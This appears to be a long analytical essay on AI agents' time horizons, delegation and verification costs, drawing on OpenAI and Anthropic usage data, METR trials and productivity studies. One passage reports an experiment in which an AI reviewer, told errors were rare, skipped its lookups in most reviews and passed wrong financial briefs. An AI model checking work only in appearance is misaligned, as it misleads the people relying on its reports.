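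Turn length is also a poor measure of progress because it depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic sells a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If an agent spent all its time producing output, fast mode would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing the work. An agent that splits a job among several copies of itself also finishes sooner. Mistakes, however, make a run longer. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long run may therefore reflect a hard task, a slow model or repeated mistakes.

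The overhang probably exists, but it has two possible explanations. People may be slow to discover what agents can do, in which case the gap should close as they learn. Or they may already know, and decide that a 50% chance of success is too low to leave an agent unsupervised. That gap would remain however well people understood their agents. The smooth rise slightly favours the first explanation.

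Later figures show heavier use, though they measure different things. In a newer Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, average use was 20 hours a week. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so a task can count even if someone stepped in several times.

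### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's data come closer to METR's question, because the company sorts tasks by how long it thinks a person would need. Its September 2026 report covers work that its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged from the sessions whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

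Success rates generally rose over the period, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still require significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure does not show that every task with an intervention would have failed without it. Anthropic lists several reasons people interrupt agents, including that their requirements changed or that they had received enough help to continue on their own.

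Some evidence suggests why a single remark from a person might rescue a long task. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading along might have noticed the contradiction. The sample included only failed runs, and most were by systems answering research questions, so the percentages may not carry over to OpenAI's agents.

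On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up reporting how often agents finished tasks without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through each pair of results, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
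|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours finished unassisted | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours finished unassisted | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This is unsurprising because monitoring probably consists largely of repeating similar checks, whereas serving code has many parts that must work together.

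OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be attributed to better models alone. In a hypothetical case where monitoring made up a fifth of the delegated tasks and serving code the rest, the success rates above would average 36%. If researchers then moved to an even split, the average would rise to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, because people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder tasks. OpenAI also changed its method for this comparison, so its September and November figures don't form one series.

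In October, agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Earlier in the year, over half of all successes in that band involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, a rough estimate is that agents completed more than 70% of the tasks, with or without help. The share of successes needing help had probably fallen by then, which would make the total lower. Even so, counting only unassisted successes could leave out a large part of what agents complete.

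Meanwhile, the amount of agent activity per person has grown quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising those 5.7 agent-workdays, or nearly 46 hours of work, could give each hour about ten minutes of attention. People are therefore watching each agent less closely, even if no single run has become longer. Running time doesn't measure quality, though, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop".

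OpenAI reported much less change in who sets the aims. Its September report says that people still choose the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text agents produced.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In November 2026 the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam used the OpenAI figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He blames a selection effect, because automatic scoring favours clean tasks over messy ones. Naam had already written sceptically about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

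Naam uses OpenAI's November report and a document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He then predicts the same models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The predicted horizon is 33 times his real-task estimate for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114.

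Naam also compares real-work horizons with that of the best model available anywhere on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he reconstructs as 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his real-work estimate for OpenAI (about twelve minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about nine minutes). His 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, while the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in the same month is a measured horizon at 50% success. An 80% horizon of nearly the same length would be a far stronger result.

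His estimate of twelve minutes at OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes in the last row of the table, so it seems a fair reading of the data. But the gap depends heavily on the choice of an 80% threshold. At 50%, OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR's 27 hours is twelve times that, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the headline ratios.

The success rate matters even more for Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The table also shows slow growth from March to October, with a rise of only about three minutes. But the implied 50% horizon more than doubled over those seven months. That is one doubling every five months, compared with METR's current estimate of 3.6 months for its own tasks. Real work seems to be falling behind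 the benchmark at either success rate, but its horizon looks almost flat only at 80%.

The 80% figures are also less certain. Agents failed more than half of the tasks in both bands, so the calculation in the table has to extrapolate a long way along the curve to reach 80%. The curve is also unusually shallow, which is expected when success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. An agent that reliably monitors training runs but usually fails at serving code will have a short 80% horizon on the two combined, even if some monitoring jobs take all day. Twelve minutes is therefore a poor guide to the longest job someone at OpenAI can sensibly hand over.

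Critics have raised several objections, to which Naam has responded. One is that OpenAI's sample contains impossible tasks. METR tries to use tasks that somebody can solve, but researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug in another team's system. Such requests cap the success rate. If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, the implied 80% horizon for October would rise from 16 minutes to about 44, and the 50% horizon to just over four hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but far from all of it. One possible reply, based on Naam's case against benchmarks, is that some real assignments turn out to be impossible, and finding this out is part of the work that clean tasks omit.

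Another objection is that the comparison relies on an extrapolated figure, since the Epoch index may not be the right basis for predicting a METR horizon. This objection has some force, because even direct measurements were very uncertain by then. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Converting a score from a different scale can only add to the error. But Naam does not rely on the index alone, because his comparison with *AI 2027* also gives large ratios.

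METR's newer measurement also allows a check that doesn't use the index. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon is 5.2 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the newest public models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is some 26 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI. On this evidence, the ratio of 133 looks too high, while the ratio of 33 holds up fairly well.

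Anthropic may also be far ahead of other companies. Naam writes that he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from an assessment of the company's progress. According to The Rundown AI, that assessment found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, went further, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

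Cotra could be right without refuting Naam, because agents can greatly speed up a laboratory even if people correct them all day. To test whether Anthropic is an exception, outsiders would need to know how often its agents finish delegated tasks of a given length without intervention, which Anthropic's published measures don't include. Google's results, slightly worse than OpenAI's by Naam's estimate, at least suggest that the gap is not limited to one company.

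## When a longer horizon makes an agent worth more

OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026. A manager deciding whether to use them also needs to know how long it takes to check an attempt. The agents save a lot of time if someone can recognise and discard a failed attempt in five minutes, but they may save none if it takes half a day to find out whether an attempt worked.

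### What counts as value

Economic value here means the human time or money that AI saves after people have checked its work and fixed its mistakes. Benchmark success doesn't account for checking and repairs, because a program does the scoring. Hours of use don't measure savings either, since an agent that gets stuck for a day logs more hours than one that finishes in ten minutes. Revenue shows what buyers pay, which can exceed their savings while they experiment and fall well below them when sellers compete on price. The definition leaves out useful work that nobody would have done by hand.

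Time saved also means little without a count of the errors that get through. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six, leaving the wrong figures for somebody else to deal with. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors let through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per hundred tasks, the result is 600 minutes per error, so the tool saves time overall only if an error takes less than that to sort out later.

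The difference between benchmark success and value can be very large. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. It had experts compare the models' work with human work, and it estimated the savings for someone who tries the model, reviews the output and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but this counted only the model's time.

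Lijo recalculates the speedup for the public part of the benchmark. An expert needs 404 minutes per task, reviewing an output takes 109 minutes (using graders' time as a stand-in), and GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce one. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the speedup is 1.12. If every output were acceptable, the speedup would still be only 3.56, which is Amdahl's law again, because reviewing would take just as long. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and a model with 80% acceptable outputs would bring the speedup to about 2.1. But no model can get much beyond 3.6 in this workflow unless reviewing becomes faster or people stop doing it.

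### The half-life model

Turning a time horizon into minutes saved requires the agent's success rate on shorter and longer tasks. METR's fitted curve gives one answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. For a task of length t and an agent with a 50% horizon of h,

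chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h and a quarter of the time when the task is twice as long. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon would reach 80% on tasks of about two and a half hours and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

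Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of a quarter. A constant failure rate implies a third, but the data were noisy enough to allow the difference. The fit is worse for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and worse still for people. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though mixing people of different ability in one curve would also produce this pattern.

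In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his earlier view that the failure rate stays constant during a task. A Weibull curve, which allows the rate to rise or fall, gave a falling rate for every model when fitted to METR's data. If the rate does fall, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. The 99% horizon also becomes very uncertain, because the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives and the data do not show which is right.

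However, the falling rate may not describe individual tasks. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are much harder per minute than others, most successes at long lengths come from the easier tasks. Average success then declines more slowly than a single half-life would predict, even though the agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like the one METR fits to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task.

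Zhao also ran a direct test, using chains of simple arithmetic in which a program could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Starting the second half as a new task, from a correct midpoint value, brought the error rate back to that of a short task. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Small models doing arithmetic are very different from coding agents, but if agents behave similarly, splitting a task and checking the intermediate result has a benefit that the half-life model leaves out.

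### Splitting a day's work or delegating it

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and an agent has an eight-hour horizon. The person could use the agent for short-step assistance, splitting the job into 16 half-hour pieces, spending three minutes checking each and redoing any failed piece by hand. Checking takes 48 minutes. Under the half-life model, the agent fails 4.2% of half-hour pieces, or about 0.68 of the 16 on average. Redoing those adds 20 minutes, so the person works for about 68 minutes in total.

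Alternatively, the person can delegate the whole job, spend 30 minutes checking each result, and rerun the agent until an attempt passes. Half of the attempts succeed, so the person checks two on average and spends 60 minutes. In general, the average time spent this way is the checking time per attempt divided by the chance of success.

If the agent's horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours, splitting the job takes about 58 minutes of a person's time and delegating it whole takes about 42. But if checking the whole job takes two hours, delegating takes 240 minutes at the 8-hour horizon and about 170 at the 16-hour one, and splitting takes far less time at both. The table extends the calculation to other horizons. Doing the job by hand always takes 480 minutes.

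| Agent's 50% horizon | Split, 3-minute checks | Delegated, 30-minute check | Delegated, 2-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 124 min | 480 min | 1,920 min |
| 4 hours | 88 min | 120 min | 480 min |
| 8 hours | 68 min | 60 min | 240 min |
| 16 hours | 58 min | 42 min | 170 min |
| 32 hours | 53 min | 36 min | 143 min |

A longer horizon helps both ways of working. With a two-hour horizon, splitting already saves about three quarters of the day, while delegating saves nothing even with the quick check. Longer horizons then add little to splitting, because the 48 minutes of checking remain. Delegating gains more from each doubling in the table, since every avoided rerun saves a whole check. But with a two-hour check, delegating can never catch up with splitting, because even a perfect agent would leave the person with 120 minutes of checking.

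Delegating the whole job can take less of the person's time than splitting it only if checking the finished job is quicker than checking all its parts. At an eight-hour horizon, the two methods take the same amount of the person's time when the whole-job check takes 34 minutes. At a 16-hour horizon, they do so when it takes 41 minutes. This break-even point stays below 48 minutes however long the horizon gets. If every half-hour of work needed three minutes of checking no matter when the person did it, splitting would always take less time, because a failure would waste less of that checking.

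If code has a good set of tests, checking the whole job might take five minutes, and delegating at an eight-hour horizon would then take only ten minutes of a person's time. But a reader may have to redo much of a strategy memo's analysis to find out whether it is sound. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, so most of the growth it has measured is on work where delegation looks best.

### Where the example could go wrong

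The half-life model probably underestimates the time splitting takes. METR's curve usually falls more gently. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the log-odds of success drop by roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. At that slope, an agent with an eight-hour horizon fails about 8% of half-hour pieces instead of 4%. Splitting then takes 88 minutes, or 71 after the horizon doubles. Delegating with the quick check takes 60 minutes, or 46 after the doubling.

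The assumption that reruns are independent matters more, and it makes delegation look better. Repeated attempts at a METR task tend to all pass or all fail. Suppose the agent always succeeds at a third of eight-hour jobs, always fails at another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, which is roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 near its horizon. Someone who gives up after three failed attempts and does the job by hand would spend about four hours on average, even with the 30-minute check. Splitting the job avoids this problem because the person redoes only the failed piece and never waits for a rerun to succeed.

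Restarting an agent from a saved point may not help with persistent failures either. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again after being restored.

Splitting a job depends on the pieces fitting together. If combining them takes an extra hour, splitting takes 128 minutes at an eight-hour horizon, more than twice as long as delegating with the quick check. The example also leaves out the extra time needed to write instructions for 16 pieces instead of one job. Some work, such as debugging, can barely be divided, because working out what the next piece is makes up much of the job.

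Both totals also assume that checks catch every failure. If each kind of check missed one failure in ten, about 9% of the delegated jobs and 7% of the split ones would contain an undetected fault. Handing the checking to another AI saves human time, but that AI can miss failures too. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when told the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong.

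### When people can stop checking

An agent could become reliable enough that checking its work isn't worth the time. In Lijo's model, this depends on how long mistakes take to find and repair and on how much damage they do if missed. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to sort out if missed, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. On the half-life model, an agent would need a horizon of about 41 hours to reach that level on half-hour pieces of work, and about 650 hours to reach it on eight-hour jobs. The user would also need to check 352 outputs without finding a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low.

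People may stop checking much earlier than that. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. The worker's best choice tends to be all or nothing, so a slight difference in how well two people spot errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread. Because the employer bears part of the loss from mistakes, skipping the check can be rational for the worker but bad for the employer.

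*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole markets. As agents take on longer tasks, the cost of automating work falls, but the cost of verifying it rises because feedback takes longer and experts are scarce. The paper predicts that competition will push companies to deploy agents without verifying their work rather than slow down. That would lend some support to the market version of the entanglement claim, but spending on autonomous agents would then overstate the agents' value, because undetected errors would offset some of the apparent savings.

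### Why doubling the horizon does not double automation

Kwa warned in his January 2026 post for METR that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, each one will probably take longer because the agent fails in more complicated ways. In the split job, raising the horizon from eight to 16 hours halves the expected number of failed pieces and saves ten minutes. If each remaining failure took an hour to fix instead of half an hour, that saving would disappear. Kwa adds that estimating the real speedup would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work themselves.

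People also still have to do some steps whatever the agent's horizon, such as meeting a client or making a decision that only a manager can make. If the eight-hour job included two hours of such work, doubling the horizon would cut the total human time for delegating it with the quick check from 180 minutes to 162, a saving of 10%, compared with almost 30% for the agent's part alone.

Where these human steps fall also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps, in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain and a person checks only the last. As in the delegated job above, the expected time spent checking a chain is the time for one check divided by the chance that every step succeeds. A step that a person must do breaks the chain and adds another point where someone has to check.

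In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes eight minutes to do by hand or six to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes six minutes by hand or three and a half to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. (The paper gives no units, so the minutes are only for illustration.) If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI for an easy step takes 8.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand, so the person does all four steps by hand in 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, using AI for both takes 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2.

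Raising AI's success rate on the easy steps to 74% would save another 1.3 minutes when they are adjacent but nothing when they alternate, because in that case doing them by hand would still be slightly faster. Above 75%, AI becomes worth using in the alternating job too. Demirer and colleagues find some sign of this in real work. They compared documented business processes with data on the use of Anthropic's models, and report that AI does a smaller share of the steps when the ones it could do are scattered through the process, even if the number of such steps is the same.

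## What people gain from AI that works in short steps under their direction

In the worked example of an eight-hour job, splitting the work into half-hour pieces saved about three quarters of the day, even though the agent's horizon was only two hours. Most people who use AI ask for one small thing at a time. This kind of help raised output in a real workplace years before agents could finish long tasks, and a person who corrects a model along the way may get it through tasks it would fail alone. Advocates of tool AI can therefore make a strong case that most of AI's value so far has needed very little autonomy, though the evidence is better for some parts of that case than for others.

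### What people ask chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues in September 2025, used an automated classifier to sort consumer conversations by topic and purpose. OpenAI puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, from a service that then had 700 million weekly users. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to National Review. About two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it. These requests are a clear example of short-step assistance, because the person supplies the draft and judges the result.

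OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals, which classifies a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October 2026 release. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1% of requests. Since July 2024, the share of requests for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%, and the share related to work had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the largest group of American work requests in early 2026 (21.6%) was about making decisions and solving problems. Someone who asks for advice and then decides is using the model much as Karnofsky's driver used Google Maps.

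People also ask AI for finished output, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that they are more than twice as likely to do so at work as outside it. They still make these requests in a chat window, one message at a time.

These figures cannot show what share of AI's value comes from short steps, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only chat users and leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex. The fall in programming help may partly reflect programmers moving to agents. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were continuing to move from collaborative chat to automated use.

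The number of users is also a poor guide to value. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey that asked 20,275 American workers how much time AI saved them. A third said at least an hour a week. The 9% who said eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved. The published findings do not separate people who hand over whole projects from people who ask many small questions. The online sample was not random, and the hours are the workers' own estimates.

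### A measured gain in customer support

The best-known study of short-step AI assistance at work examined a tool that predates ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021. It used a model from the GPT-3 family to follow each text conversation with a customer and suggest replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Because the company gave workers the tool at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

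*Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper, found that customer support workers with an AI tool that suggested replies resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The version published in 2025 reported an average gain of 15% and found small declines in quality among the most skilled.

Those models are long obsolete, but the study still has advantages over most later evidence. It measured output from the company's records, so nobody had to guess how much time they had saved, and the results already included the time support agents spent reading and correcting suggestions. Support work also suits this kind of help because each suggestion is short and the agent sending it can judge it quickly.

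### Scientists' savings and the time they spend checking

Scientists report much larger gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and reported an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. That average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all 637 is probably lower. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

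Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five.

The extra time does not lead directly to more discoveries either. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Codreanu and colleagues also found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Delegation has the same limit, because the hypotheses an agent produces overnight still have to wait for laboratory testing.

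The survey counts every kind of AI use, so it doesn't isolate work done in short steps. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how scientists work with a chatbot, using over half a million messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may also have checked many other answers outside the chat, for instance by reading the original paper.

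### Experienced developers and METR's trials

METR's first randomised trial is the best evidence against the case for short steps. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an editor in which an AI proposes changes to code. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

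This result is fairly consistent with the support study, because in both, AI helped least when people already knew the work thoroughly. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading code they then threw away. The model also lacked their knowledge of the project unless somebody typed it in.

The trial also weakens surveys of time saved as evidence. The developers' estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points, and in the wrong direction, on tasks they had just finished. The scientists' seven hours may still be real, since their work is different and most of them were using newer models. But the figure is better evidence of how useful they find AI than of how many hours they gained.

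METR (2026) tried to update the estimate with an experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, the original developers now finished tasks 18% faster (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new developers finished them 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

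METR considers both numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long any task had taken.

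The missing tasks could greatly change the estimated speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back a fifth of their work, measured in hours, and AI would have halved the time it took, the overall saving would be about 15% instead of 6%. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially, but it has no trustworthy figure for how much.

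Even a reliable figure would not have shown how much people gain from working with AI in short steps. Developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, so the later gains mix step-by-step help with delegation. The early trial came closer to isolating short-step help, and it found a productivity loss. But it tested early-2025 models with developers who knew their projects unusually well, which is close to the worst case for an assistant.

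### Chat compared with single automated calls

The most direct data on human steering come from the January Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), which compares a million conversations in the Claude chat app with a million records from Anthropic's programming interface for businesses (API). Both samples are from 13 to 20 November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In a chat, the user can reply, correct a mistake or change the request, whereas each API record contains only one request and one response.

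Claude rated whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. Anthropic then averaged the results by task type, using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each platform, it fitted a straight line relating success rate to task length.

| | Chat conversations | Single automated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated successful | 67% | 49% |
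| Average time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share in computing and mathematics | 36% | 52% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

For automated calls, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extrapolate to estimate where it would reach 50%, at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, was about two hours. Anthropic suggests that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct mistakes at each turn.

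Steering appears to make the reachable task more than five times as long, though that ratio depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the chat line passes through the overall averages, with 67% success at 3.1 hours, success falls by only about one percentage point for each extra hour, so small errors in the ratings change the 50% length a lot. If Claude rated conversations five points too generously, the 50% length would drop from 19 hours to about 14, and with a ten-point error it would be below 10.

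Comparing success at the same task length is safer. At 3.5 hours, automated calls succeeded half the time and conversations about two thirds of the time. On METR's usual slope, where the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a gain of that size would raise the 50% length from 3.5 hours to just under eight. If steering caused the difference, its effect is still large.

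### Steering or easier tasks

By Anthropic's measures, chat's higher success rate is not due to easier tasks. Chat tasks would have taken a person almost twice as long on average as API tasks, and Claude judged them more likely to be tasks the users couldn't have done alone. The mix of subjects also explains little of the gap. Software development in chat had a success rate of 61%. If that held for all computing tasks in chat, other chat tasks must have succeeded about 70% of the time, and giving chat the API's share of computing work would lower its average by only about 1.5 percentage points.

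As Anthropic notes, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and users choose which ones to bring. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas people learn what a chatbot is good at and stop asking for the rest. In the fitted lines, success fell much less with task length in real use than in METR's tests. On METR's usual slope, a system with a 50% length of 3.5 hours would complete about 84% of half-hour tasks, but automated calls completed only 60% or so of tasks under an hour. At five hours and above, the calls did about as well as METR's slope predicts, or slightly better. One likely reason is that people mostly bring long tasks when they expect the model to succeed. Errors in Claude's time estimates would also flatten the lines, and a flatter line raises the extrapolated figure of 19 hours.

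The API records are also hard to compare with conversations because, as Anthropic explains in a footnote, some come from the middle of a longer session. An agent fixing a bug might make thirty calls, and an early one may contain only a request to open a file. Judged alone, that call has not fixed the bug, even if the whole run does. So the 49% is a success rate for single responses, not for autonomous agents, and it is being compared with a rate for whole conversations. Some of the benefit of a conversation could come simply from having more attempts, which an agent can also get without a person by running tests and reading the error messages.

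Ratings of conversations can also be wrong, because a user who gives up without complaining may look satisfied, and one who settles for less halfway through has made the task easier.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers offer a partial check, because their agents ran for many steps. Human help may have doubled the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents finished, from 35% to about 70%. On METR's slope, a difference that large would mean that agents with human help could finish tasks about five times as long. This is close to Anthropic's raw ratio, but it holds only if every intervention was necessary. Steering very likely helps, but a factor of two seems more defensible than a factor of five. Measuring the effect properly would require giving the same model the same tasks and choosing at random which attempts a person may guide.

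### Whether short steps capture most of the value

A rough comparison using Anthropic's averages suggests that chat saves more time per task than automated calls, assuming a person redoes every failed task by hand. An average chat task takes 15 minutes with AI and 3.1 hours by hand, and it fails 33% of the time. Including the rework, it takes about 76 minutes on average and saves 110 minutes. An average automated call takes five minutes with AI and 1.7 hours by hand, and it fails 51% of the time, so it takes about 57 minutes with rework and saves 45. These averages are Claude's own estimates, and many users would never have done the work without AI.

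Anthropic's projections for the whole economy are closer together. After adjusting for failures, the company estimates that widespread AI use would add 1.2 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over a decade if it followed the chat pattern, and 1.0 if it followed the API pattern. These figures don't measure where most of the value is now, because that depends on how many tasks each kind of use handles, and a business can run millions of automated calls without anyone typing.

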